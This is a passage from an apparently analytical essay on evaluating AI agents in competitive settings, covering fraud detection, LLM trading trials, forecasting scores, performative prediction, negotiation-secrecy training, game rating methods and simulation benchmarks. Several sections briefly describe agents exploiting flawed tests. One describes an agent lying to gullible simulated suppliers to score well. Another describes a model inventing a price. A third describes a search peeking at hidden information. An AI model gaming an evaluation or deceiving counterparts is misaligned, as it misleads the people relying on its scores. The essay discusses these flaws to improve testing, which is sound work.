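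On 55 high-value frauds, the same model's detection rate was 16 percentage points lower than that of the detector that was never updated. To improve it, Tan and colleagues had a language model study the fraud model's confirmed mistakes each week and propose simple rules. An ordinary program tested each rule against past outcomes before adopting it. With these rules, the system's detection rate on the high-value frauds was 11 percentage points higher than that of the never-updated detector.

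Testing the rules seems to have been essential. When Tan and colleagues let models write free-form lessons to themselves, the lessons became too broad. GPT-5.4 blocked 41% of all payments, compared with 6% when it used tested rules. The shop-running agents that followed false notes for months had a similar problem, and this experiment suggests they could be helped by testing lessons against past outcomes, where those are available. The evidence on sudden attacks is weaker because there was only one.

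Even a defence that keeps working may only move the fraud elsewhere. The European Union's banking regulator, EBA (2025), reported with the European Central Bank that strong customer authentication, such as confirming a payment on a phone, still works against the frauds it was designed for, but criminals increasingly trick customers into making the payments themselves. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, so by that measure the defenders are roughly keeping pace.

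### Why a good trade stops working

Suppose a share reliably rises from $100 on Monday to $102 on Tuesday. Traders who notice will buy on Monday, which might push Monday's price up to $101, and sell on Tuesday, which might push Tuesday's price down to $101.50. The gain would then shrink from $2 to 50 cents. If buying and selling costs 50 cents, traders would earn nothing, although the original pattern was real.

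In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call this property of optimisation "self-undermining". The more aggressively a system exploits a past pattern, the faster others adapt and erase it. Their argument is theoretical and concerns AI in general, but it fits trading especially well. Studying a Go opening in old games doesn't make the opening worse, but old prices come from a market in which the program wasn't trading, so nobody had adapted to it.

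A trader can also make money without finding any such pattern, by owning shares while the market rises. Investors therefore split a return into the part explained by *beta*, which measures how strongly the holdings move with the market, and *alpha*, the part left over. If the market rises 10%, holdings with a beta of 1.2 should gain about 12%. An agent that gained 13% with those holdings would have an alpha of one percentage point.

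*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) applied this test to six language models trading on historical share prices. Some agents beat a fund that tracks the US market, but overall their returns came from beta rather than alpha. The agents bought shares in the companies with the best news, but their news scores didn't predict returns, and they earned just as much when they were given no headlines. Share prices may already have reflected the news by the time the agents acted.

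*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found much the same with ten models trading Chinese shares. Both tests hid companies' names because a model might otherwise pick shares that its training data showed had gone up.

### Trading with live prices

Live trials avoid that problem, since nobody knows tomorrow's prices. The largest one covered here, described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), involved 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. All used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to trade 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies that began as jokes. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The second group lost money and did worse than a comparable group of ordinary traders.

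These agents followed settings and strategies that their users wrote, so the trial measured people and models together. Memecoins are also an odd test of investing skill. But agents have done poorly in other kinds of trading too. *LiveOption* (2026) tested them on options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and the typical return was negative in every task.

Older machine-learning methods have this problem as well as language models. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) reports that the older methods did well on past prices but much worse in live trading with pretend money.

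*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports the main result pointing the other way. Over two months of live trading, one agent achieved a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares and beat holding them. (The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies.) The agent's design mattered more than which of five language models it used. If the ratio is annualized, its standard error after two months is about 2.5. The result would therefore be impressive if the agent had been chosen in advance, but it is less so because it was among the best of many combinations of agent, model and asset.

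A trial with pretend money also hides the effect in the Monday-and-Tuesday example. An order that never reaches the market can't move the price or alert anyone else, so an agent could succeed in the trial and still fail once it had a large sum to invest.

There is little evidence that a general-purpose language model can beat the market using public information. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* points out that an agent with its own data or a tested signal would be a different case. Most of these trials also used models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4. A better model might find patterns that others miss, but if many traders can rent the same model, they will all compete for the same gains.

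### Forecasting world events

Questions such as whether a government will fall by March give late feedback, but they are otherwise easier to learn from than trading or fraud detection. Forecasters eventually learn the answer whatever they predicted, so their predictions don't determine which outcomes they see. They can also forecast thousands of questions at once, and most events are unaffected by the forecast.

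Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench in 2024 as a continuing test in which models and people forecast events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in past forecasting contests) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. Two forecasters who were equally sure of every answer, and right as often as they expected to be, would get those scores if one was right about 91%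 of the time and the other about 89%.

Extrapolating from the trend up to then, the institute projected that models would match people around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison is more than a year old and doesn't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models, so it doesn't show that people are still ahead.

Language models came close to leading experts at forecasting but showed no clear edge in trading. This fits the idea that competitors cause much of the difficulty in markets. However, the two tasks also have different standards, since a forecaster can score well by agreeing with an accurate crowd, while a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to trade.

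### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Publishing a prediction or acting on it can change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative prediction* in a 2020 paper. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that brings out voters for the underdog.

*Strategic classification* is a closely related problem in which people change what a system sees to get a better decision. If a bank blocks payments over $500 from new devices, a thief can spend $490. The rule looked accurate on old data because thieves had no reason then to stay under $500. Some people respond by actually improving their behavior. For example, a lender that rewards customers for paying on time may get more customers who do.

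The obvious remedy is to retrain on new data, but whether that works depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a bank divides its investigators between online fraud and telephone scams. Each month it predicts what percentage of fraud will be online, p, and assigns that percentage of its investigators to online fraud. Criminals move away from wherever the investigators are, so the actual online percentage is

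90 − kp,

or zero if that is negative. The bank then uses the actual figure as its next prediction.

If k = 0.5, a first prediction of 90 makes the online share fall to 45. The bank predicts 45 the next month, and the share rises to 67.5. The share then moves to 56.3, 61.9 and 59.1, and eventually settles at 60, where the prediction comes true.

If k = 1.2, a prediction of 90 drives online fraud down to zero. The bank then predicts zero and moves all its investigators to telephone scams, the online share jumps back to 90, and the cycle repeats forever. A prediction of about 41 would come true, but retraining never reaches it, because each month's error is 1.2 times the last one, in the opposite direction, until the predictions alternate between 0 and 90. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

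A smaller step helps the bank, as it did Ana and Ben. If the bank moves its prediction only halfway toward the latest figure, the predictions with k = 1.2 go from 90 to 45, 40.5 and 40.95, and soon settle near 40.9. More data wouldn't help, since every month's figure is exact, and retraining more often would only make the cycle faster.

However, the bank's real goal is to lose less money, and the division of investigators under which its predictions come true may not be the one that keeps losses lowest.

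A patient opponent adds another difficulty because it can mislead the learner now to gain later. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) studied a learner that repeatedly deals with one such agent, who has private information and may lie about it. They proved that the learner's regret, its total loss relative to the best policy, can be kept roughly proportional to √T over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

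Part of their solution is for the learner to wait before acting on what the agent reports, so that the agent has to wait for any benefit from lying. An agent that values each later round at 90% of the one before would value a benefit 50 rounds away at about half a percent of its full size. Delay can therefore help a learner, but the proof assumes a single agent with stable preferences who discounts the future. A bank faces many criminals, and new ones keep arriving with new methods.

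### Will agents learn these skills from experience?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect agents to overcome many of these limits by learning in the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These agents would learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects, such as exam results for a tutor or sleep and heart rate for a health adviser. They cite AlphaProof as an early success. This mathematics program started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising.

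Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does at tasks with checkable answers and at open-ended ones. AlphaProof could learn from checked answers because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, whereas a negotiator has no such test of whether a different offer would have got a better deal.

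Evidence from fraud detection partly supports Silver and Sutton. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests, the most valuable labels came from the detector's own alerts, so the detector was in a sense learning from its actions. *SHERLOCK* reports that its system reached a new high after each of two rounds of retraining within 90 days, first 86% and then 87%. But human experts supplied the answers in both cases, and a language model's existing knowledge helped more against the sudden attack at Coinbase than a detector's recent experience did.

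Slow outcomes limit this kind of learning too. An agent might avoid the wait by practising in a learned model of the world, which Silver and Sutton expect agents to use for planning. Rozanov and colleagues object that such a model needs plenty of real data and will differ from reality in ways that matter. Past payments, for instance, contain no examples of a type of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

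The trading results complicate the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks. Profit is about as easy to check as any business outcome, yet language models showed no clear skill at earning it. A checkable result therefore isn't enough when competitors respond. These trials don't count against Silver and Sutton's argument, because they tested models without training them on months of their own trades.

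### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

The divide would matter less if skills from checkable tasks carried over to open ones. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on how well a model protects the person it represents. In one part, the model had to make progress in a dispute or negotiation without revealing facts the other side could exploit, such as a tenant's maximum rent. In the other, it had to make a decision for a client despite misleading information, such as a fake endorsement.

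They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics. Training on school-level problems made it better at mathematics but worse at both parts of the test. Longer training on harder problems slightly improved its combined score for progress and secrecy, but made its decisions for clients considerably worse. Training on stories didn't help consistently either. The model's score for keeping secrets improved partly because its replies had become less useful.

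Training on the task itself worked much better. The small model practised replying to another language model, which tried to work out the client's secrets from each reply. Leakage, the share of sensitive information revealed, weighted by importance, fell from 58% to 19%, while the small model's score for making progress rose from 52% to 60%. Against a different model not used in training, it kept 86.5% of the improvement in secrecy. When Huang and colleagues removed the opponent's guessing from training and instead scored replies against a fixed list of secrets, leakage was about 23 points higher.

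This is good evidence that a small model doesn't become a better negotiator just by learning mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, whose training is much broader. Without this special practice, Claude Opus 4.8 gave away 11% and GPT-5.5 gave away 19%, far less than the untrained small model. Something in their general training must have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it was mathematics, greater size or practice on similar conversations.

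Strategic skill doesn't seem to carry over reliably between games either. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight models by having them play one another at five simple games. Llama 3.3 70B did best in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but came second to last in Chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, came first in both Chicken and a sealed-bid auction. This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because no model was trained on one game and tested on another.

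Mammadli and colleagues also tried programs that learn which model to send into each round. Versions designed for opponents that change did no better than a simple one that assumed a fixed opponent. But each program had only one run of 300 rounds, and results in these games vary a lot.

No study reviewed here trains a system on a large game such as Stratego and then tests it on negotiation. The nearest evidence favours practising on the task itself, or something very close to it. That partly supports Kapoor and colleagues, because gains on checkable tasks didn't spread to an open one. But the evidence also shows that more tasks can become trainable. Negotiation did once Huang and colleagues used a language model as a judge, whose leakage scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.78).

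What the agent learns then depends on what the judge can see. A judge can read a reply and tell whether it reveals the tenant's maximum rent, but not whether the landlord will renew the lease next year. To train the agent to win renewals, a firm would again have to wait to see whether the landlord renewed.

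## How many trials are needed, and what do ratings hide?

Every score reported so far, whether in games won, chips or bank balance, depends partly on luck. Before crediting a system with skill, an evaluator has to work out what scores luck alone could have produced.

Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, lost one and drew four. Suppose the two were equally strong, so that each of the 16 decisive games was a coin toss. Sixteen tosses can fall in 2^16 = 65,536 ways. In one of them Ataraxos wins every game, and in 16 it wins exactly 15, so the chance of a result at least this good is

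17/65,536 ≈ 0.00026.

This is a *p-value*, the probability of doing at least this well by luck if there is no real difference. Sokota and colleagues report the same figure but warn that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was studying the program and changing his play. If he tried one bad plan in four games, the four losses would be closer to one piece of evidence than four. In the extreme case, the decisive games would amount to only four independent results, all won by Ataraxos, and the p-value would be 1/16, or about 6%. The exact p-value therefore isn't reliable, but the score is still impressive because only Niemeijer could adapt, which should have helped him.

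Closer matches are much weaker evidence of a difference in skill. Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer 26–21 at Barrage Stratego, but a player only as strong as Niemeijer would do at least that well about 28% of the time.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its *power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, in either direction, and ask for 80% power. If a player's true win rate is p and there are no draws, the number of games needed to tell it from 50% is about

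n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of games. A 50-game match would detect a 55% player less than one time in ten.

### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker needs far more hands than these figures suggest, because a few large pots can outweigh hundreds of small ones. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of two-player no-limit hold'em in which the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 26 chips, or 13 big blinds. A player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands gains only 0.1 chips a hand on average. For that edge to equal two standard errors, the players need (2 × 26/0.1)², or about 270,000 hands. An earlier poker program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four professionals over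 seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

One remedy is to deal the same cards twice, with the players in opposite seats. A player who gets the good cards the first time plays against them the second time, so the player's two results tend to move in opposite directions. If their correlation is ρ, the match needs 1 + ρ times as many hands as one with independent deals, so a correlation of −0.5 would halve the number.

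Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another, uses such paired deals. It plays each sequence of 100 hands twice (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). The pairing is imperfect because the models remember earlier hands and adjust to their opponent, so the two runs diverge. Pairing also doesn't remove the luck in the players' own random choices, such as a bluff that happens to meet a strong hand.

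AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes some of that luck too. It requires knowing the policy of at least one player, which is usually possible if that player is a program. Ana and Ben's card game shows how it works. Ana bluffs with a third of her low cards and averages a third of a chip per hand, but a single hand can bring her anything from −2 to +2. An evaluator who knows her policy can score each hand in two steps:

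1. Average over the cards Ana might have held. Three-quarters of her bets come with a high card, so a called bet scores ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 chip, whichever card she really had. A bet that Ben folds to also scores 1, and giving up scores −1.
2. Correct for the luck in what she did. Ana bets in two-thirds of hands, so the average score is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. The evaluator subtracts ⅔ from the score when she bets and adds 4/3 when she gives up.

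Every hand now scores exactly ⅓, so a single hand reveals Ana's true average.

In a real game the evaluator has to estimate what each position is worth. Poor estimates leave more noise but don't favour either player, because the corrections still average zero. Over a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the 270,000 hands become about 26,000. Correcting only for the luck of the cards would have saved about a third of the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT reduced the noise even more for DeepStack, another poker program.

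The AIVAT correction can reverse the apparent result. Pluribus lost chips overall playing against five people at a time, but its corrected results showed superhuman play, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026).

The same paper shows how to abuse the method. Kim and Sandholm chose the position estimates for the published Pluribus hands after seeing the results. One set of estimates made all 14 players win about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could "prove" that any given player had won or that the same player had lost. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct. An evaluator can prevent this abuse by fixing the estimates before the match. Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to uncertain estimates, which reduced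 the number of hands needed by up to a further 43% but can introduce bias.

### One ladder, three Elo settings

Elo ratings combine results against many opponents into one number per player. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), so an upset moves it more than an expected win.

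The formula assumes that differences in strength add up along a chain of players. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C equally often, A should beat C four times in five. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often preserve the order, so A beats C more than half the time, but not at the rate the formula predicts.

The choice of K can also matter a great deal. A rating reflects roughly a player's last 400/K games. Straka and colleagues recomputed the Generals.io ladder from all 173,776 ranked games in their two-month test, starting all 14,616 players at the same rating. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 62 days at random from the 62 in the record, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the ratings from those days' games. They did this 20,000 times for each K.

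| K | Recent games reflected | Program's lead | Chance that another player rates at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | about 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | about 10 | 156 | 25% |

The program ranks first in all three rows, which use the same games, and its lead is about the same with K = 40 as with K = 10. But when a rating depends on only ten games, one of the thousands of other players is quite likely to be on a lucky streak. The chance at K = 40 falls from 25% to 11% when only the 571 players with at least 100 games are counted.

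For judging strength over two months, the lower K makes more sense, and the world chess federation uses K = 10 for its strong established players. An evaluator could still pick the most favorable value after seeing the results, so it helps that Straka and colleagues published all three. They also tried OpenSkill, which tracks how uncertain each rating is. It gave the program a 98% to 99% chance of being better than all 571 regular players. When they assumed a rating becomes less certain while the player is inactive, the chance fell to between 65% and 72%.

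The program's direct record against the best human players doesn't depend on any of these settings. The p-value is below 10^−14 for its record against Mithraaaa and 0.032 for its record against shimatetsu. Its first place in ten weekly standings is weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be. Straka and colleagues point out that the standings form one continuous record, because each week's rating carries over from the week before.

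### What one number per player cannot express

If one rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, a single rating for each cannot put every winner above the player it beats. If they meet equally often, they end up with about the same Elo rating, which predicts a 50% score in matches that one side always wins. Most real games mix such cycles with ordinary differences in strength, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023).

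A rating also depends on who else takes part. Suppose a second copy of the scissors player joins. The table gives each player's score against every opponent, followed by three possible ratings.

| Player | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Copy | Average against others | Nash averaging | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 40% |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 | 20% |
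| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Copy of scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Adding copies of scissors to a rock-paper-scissors tournament makes rock the best player by average score and paper the worst, although no player's skill has changed. Near-copies are common on AI leaderboards, where a developer may enter several versions of one model. In simulations, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) found that adding eight clones to each field of eight agents generally increased ranking errors.

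*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced *Nash averaging*, which removes this effect. The method treats the table as a game in which two people each choose a player to represent them. It uses the Nash equilibrium that spreads choices as evenly as possible. In this example, rock and paper are each chosen a third of the time, and the two scissors players split the remaining third, which scissors had to itself before it was copied. A player's rating is its average score against this mixture. Rock's rating is −⅓ + ⅙ + ⅙ = 0, and the other players' ratings are also 0.

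Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, and it can ignore most of the data. Suppose one player beats every other player 51% of the time. The equilibrium consists of that player alone, so all the others get the same rating, even if one of them beats the rest 90% of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks when many other results are available.

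α-Rank, from a 2019 paper of the same name, also handles games with more players and mixed interests. It imagines a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Occasionally a newcomer tries another strategy at random, and if it beats the current one, the whole population switches. A strategy's rating is the share of time the population spends using it. With only rock, paper and scissors, each gets a third. After the copy of scissors is added, two of the three alternatives can displace paper, but only one can displace rock. The population therefore leaves paper twice as quickly, and paper's share is half of rock's. α-Rank reveals the cycle, but a copy can still change the ranking.

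α-Rank is also sensitive to noise, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) shows. Its strictest form treats a 51% win rate the same as a 99% one. If strategy A truly beats B 51% of the time, A still has about a 38% chance of winning fewer than half of 100 games, and the modelled population would then switch from A to B instead of from B to A. A setting called α controls how strongly the population favours the better strategy. *OpenSpiel* (2019) recommends setting it high enough or trying a range of values. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general rating that doesn't change when copies of a strategy are added.

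### Kaggle Game Arena

Game Arena uses a different measure for each of its games. Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched it in 2025 with an eight-model knockout exhibition, but Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official rankings come from matches between every pair. A knockout is a poor way to find the best model because a player with a 60% chance of beating each opponent has only a 22% chance of winning three rounds in a row.

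In the chess tests that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, each pair of models played 40 games, half with each colour. The researchers fitted Elo-style ratings to all the results at once and set the lowest rating to zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1,325 and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1,297, but the 95% interval for each is about 200 points wide, so their order is uncertain.

The poker models were ranked by big blinds won per 100 hands, and each played about 180,000 hands. Grok 4 came third of ten, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won very large amounts from weak players, including GPT-5 mini, the worst in the field. With fewer weak players, Grok 4 might have ranked lower.

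Werewolf is harder to rate because it is a team game. Two of its eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. When one model played all eight seats under the standard rules, the villagers' side won 73% of 500 games, so a model that often played on that side would have looked strong. The researchers changed the rules until the villagers' side won only 57%. They then computed ratings from an imaginary game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the role that best separates them. A correlated equilibrium of this game determines how much each role and opponent counts in the ratings.

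The Werewolf results contained no cycles over all 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average. An apparent cycle can therefore be noise, and an evaluator should collect more games before deciding that one number per model isn't enough.

No single game's ranking measures general strategic skill. In early 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In poker, Pro came eighth and Flash sixth.

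### Errors that look like weak play

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that all the Game Arena rankings measure outcomes. An outcome doesn't show whether the loser chose a bad strategy or broke a rule. In chess, a model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses the game, and the weakest models often needed more than ten retries to finish a game.

The MindGames contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference shows how badly this can distort a ranking. It attracted 944 agents from 76 teams, and *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses the errors in its final stage. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find certain words on the board. An illegal clue loses the game immediately, and such clues ended 339 of 879 games (38.6%).

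Suppose two agents play equally well in games without illegal clues, but A loses 5% of their games by giving an illegal clue and B loses 25% that way. A wins that 25% and half of the remaining 70%, or 60% in total. This gives A a 70-point Elo lead, which comes from breaking the rules less often rather than from choosing better clues.

Errors occurred in 50.3% of games of Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf. The top agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. Among the top models, games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left hardly any time for deception or detective work. The agent's rating is therefore mostly evidence that it could keep playing legally while others failed, though it may also have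 been good at deception and detective work.

As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that a high rank mainly reflects surviving other players' mistakes if more than about 30% of games contain errors and those that end early typically do so before half their expected length. A low error rate can also mislead. The contest's version of the prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid answer with "cooperate".

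Following the rules matters in real work, so reporting errors separately from the results of completed games is more useful than ignoring them. Discarding every game with an error can introduce another bias. In Game Arena's chess games, weaker models made more illegal moves as the game went on and their position got worse, so discarding those games would remove many of their losses.

### Three runs of a long simulation

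An evaluator can repeat a card game thousands of times, but a simulated company takes much longer to run. CEO-Bench gave each model three runs of 500 days and ranked models by their best run. The best run is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose an agent earns $10 million one time in three and goes bankrupt otherwise. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so the agent's best run will usually show $10 million.

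Three runs are also too few to estimate the bankruptcy rate precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for its true bankruptcy rate would be 9% to 99%. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, but an agent that goes bankrupt 63% of the time would survive three runs in a row about once in 20 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's bankruptcy rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a bankruptcy.

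All the CEO-Bench runs also used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's chance events. More runs with that seed would show how much an agent's results vary in one market, but not how it would do in another. If results vary by σ_m from market to market and by σ_r between runs in the same market, then with s seeds and r runs for each, the variance of the average is

σ_m²/s + σ_r²/(sr).

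Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and there is enough money for 12 runs. Running one seed 12 times gives a variance of 1 + 1/12, or about 1.08. Running 12 seeds once each gives 1/12 + 1/12, or about 0.17.

The thousands of customers in a run are all in the same market and respond to the same earlier decisions, so each run still counts as only one result when judging the agent's strategy as a whole.

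Running every agent and the rule-based baseline on the same seeds would make comparisons between them less noisy, as paired deals do in poker. This benefit would probably shrink over 500 days, because two agents that make different decisions in the first month soon face different customers and a different competitor.

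## How can a test measure skill and not a flaw in the simulation?

More seeds make an average more precise, but they don't correct a fault that every simulated market shares. If the suppliers in a simulation believe every claim a customer makes, an agent that lies will do well on all 12 seeds, and its high average will reflect the suppliers' gullibility rather than the agent's skill.

### Suppliers that believe anything

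A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reports that the Princeton researchers who built CEO-Bench see this as a weakness, because such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. The supplier that matched Claude Opus 5.5's invented soda price is a mild example. Fan and colleagues add that such suppliers' replies vary from run to run, which also makes the scores noisier.

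In CEO-Bench, a formula decides how large clients bargain. The client works out P, the most it would pay for the quality on offer. If the agent asks for more than that, the client makes a counter-offer, which on turn r is

P − γ^r (P − fP),

where f is the fraction of P that it offers first and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later offers rise. Suppose P is $100, f is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. Counting turns from zero, the client offers $60, $80, $90 and $95. No amount of charm will get it above $100. But patience always pays until the client reaches its limit on turns and stops replying, whereas a real buyer might lower an offer or go elsewhere.

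In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules make the decisions and a language model only puts them into words. The agent has an ordinary conversation, but eloquence can't change the price there either. Neither design measures honest persuasion, which matters in real bargaining.

CEO-Bench lets the agent's writing affect the results in one way, through social media posts. Each customer group's reaction to the posts gets a score from −1 to 1, which affects how many new customers sign up. The simulator caps this effect, which limits how much a flaw in the scoring can distort the results.

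Explicit rules can also be unrealistic. Claude Opus 4.8's plan to remove weak products to help the others was bound to fail in MerchantBench, where demand for one product doesn't depend on what else the shop sells. The plan might have worked in a real shop, so its failure was partly due to the simulator. A reader can find this gap in the published rules, but nobody can list all the assumptions behind a language model's responses when it plays a supplier.

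An evaluator can check for gullible simulated suppliers by running a script that makes absurd offers, such as promising to buy a million cans next month in return for half price today. If a supplier agrees, the test needs fixing before any agent takes it.

### Opponents the agent has never met

An agent can also score well because it has learned its opponents' habits. The racing drones that had trained together hardly ever collided, but they did much worse when each raced copies of itself.

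DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, tests how well agents do among players they never encountered in training. Developers can train their agents in a small game world by any method. In the test, these agents fill some of the player slots, and unfamiliar players fill the rest. Only the tested agents' rewards count. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, and in others a single one joins an established group.

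In one of these worlds, players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Suppose that in a group trained together, two players always clean and the others always eat. The group scores well, but four copies of an eater would starve. A good visitor would eat when others are cleaning and clean when nobody else does.

Melting Pot also trained most of the unfamiliar players by reinforcement learning, sometimes with special rewards that made a player behave in a particular way, such as cooperating only with cooperators. This made it practical to build more than 80 scenarios. The scenarios revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that had not shown in their training scores.

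The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, applied the same idea to language-model agents in negotiations and collective-action problems. The organisers' results, published in December 2025, showed that agents were still far from cooperating reliably with strangers, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. It is useful to report what share of an improvement remains against an unfamiliar opponent, as Huang and colleagues did for their negotiation model, because this separates general skill from familiarity with one opponent.

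Unfamiliar opponents are informative only if they differ from the familiar ones and from each other. Four versions of one language model may behave mostly alike. Developers will start training against any opponent that becomes public, so an evaluator needs to keep some private and replace them from time to time.

### Answers that leak

A model tested on past events may already know what happened. Even a little of this *leakage* can change a conclusion. Suppose a model with GPT-4.5's ForecastBench score of 0.101 took a test on past events and confidently remembered the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its score would improve to 0.8 × 0.101, or about 0.081, and it would appear to match the superforecasters. ForecastBench avoids this because all its questions are about the future.

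An agent can fairly use general knowledge of the past. MerchantBench follows real sales from June 2025 to May 2026, which peak around China's big online shopping festivals. Any merchant would know to prepare for the one on 11 November, but knowing which product would suddenly sell well that week would be leakage.

A program that searches ahead can see hidden information by accident. In *Slay the Spire 2*, the same random seed and the same choices always produce the same cards, so a search that copies the running game can see which cards will come next. Suppose defending wins a fight 60% of the time, and attacking wins only if the next card is a shield, which happens half the time. A player who can't see the next card does best by defending, and wins 60% of the time. A search that sees the card attacks when it is a shield and defends otherwise, which raises the win rate to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5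 × 60% = 80% without any more skill.

Chen and colleagues, who trained the programs for this game, had their search redraw the hidden randomness before looking ahead. They also sorted the list of cards still to come, so that its order didn't reveal the order of the draws. On seeds that the programs hadn't played in training, the search raised the win rate by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the character. A much larger gain would have been a reason to check whether the search had access to hidden information.

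The programs received some legitimate help, such as the game's own calculation of how much damage each card would do after all adjustments. A person could work this out, but removing such calculations lowered one character's win rate by 8.3 points. Reporting that drop shows readers how much the performance depends on the help.

A test has to keep hidden information out of an agent's reach, because telling the agent not to look isn't enough. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in code for their version of Werewolf, described in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Only the game engine holds the secret roles. It sends each agent a plain text record of what that agent is allowed to know, with no link back to the engine's data.

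A published test can also end up in the training data of later models. CEO-Bench released full records of its runs, all of which used the same seed. The code for E-Commerce Bench is public, and its dishonest suppliers follow the same rules in every run. A model trained on this material might avoid those suppliers without learning to recognise dishonesty. Private seeds and new supplier names would help.

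### A baseline that stayed put while the models fell

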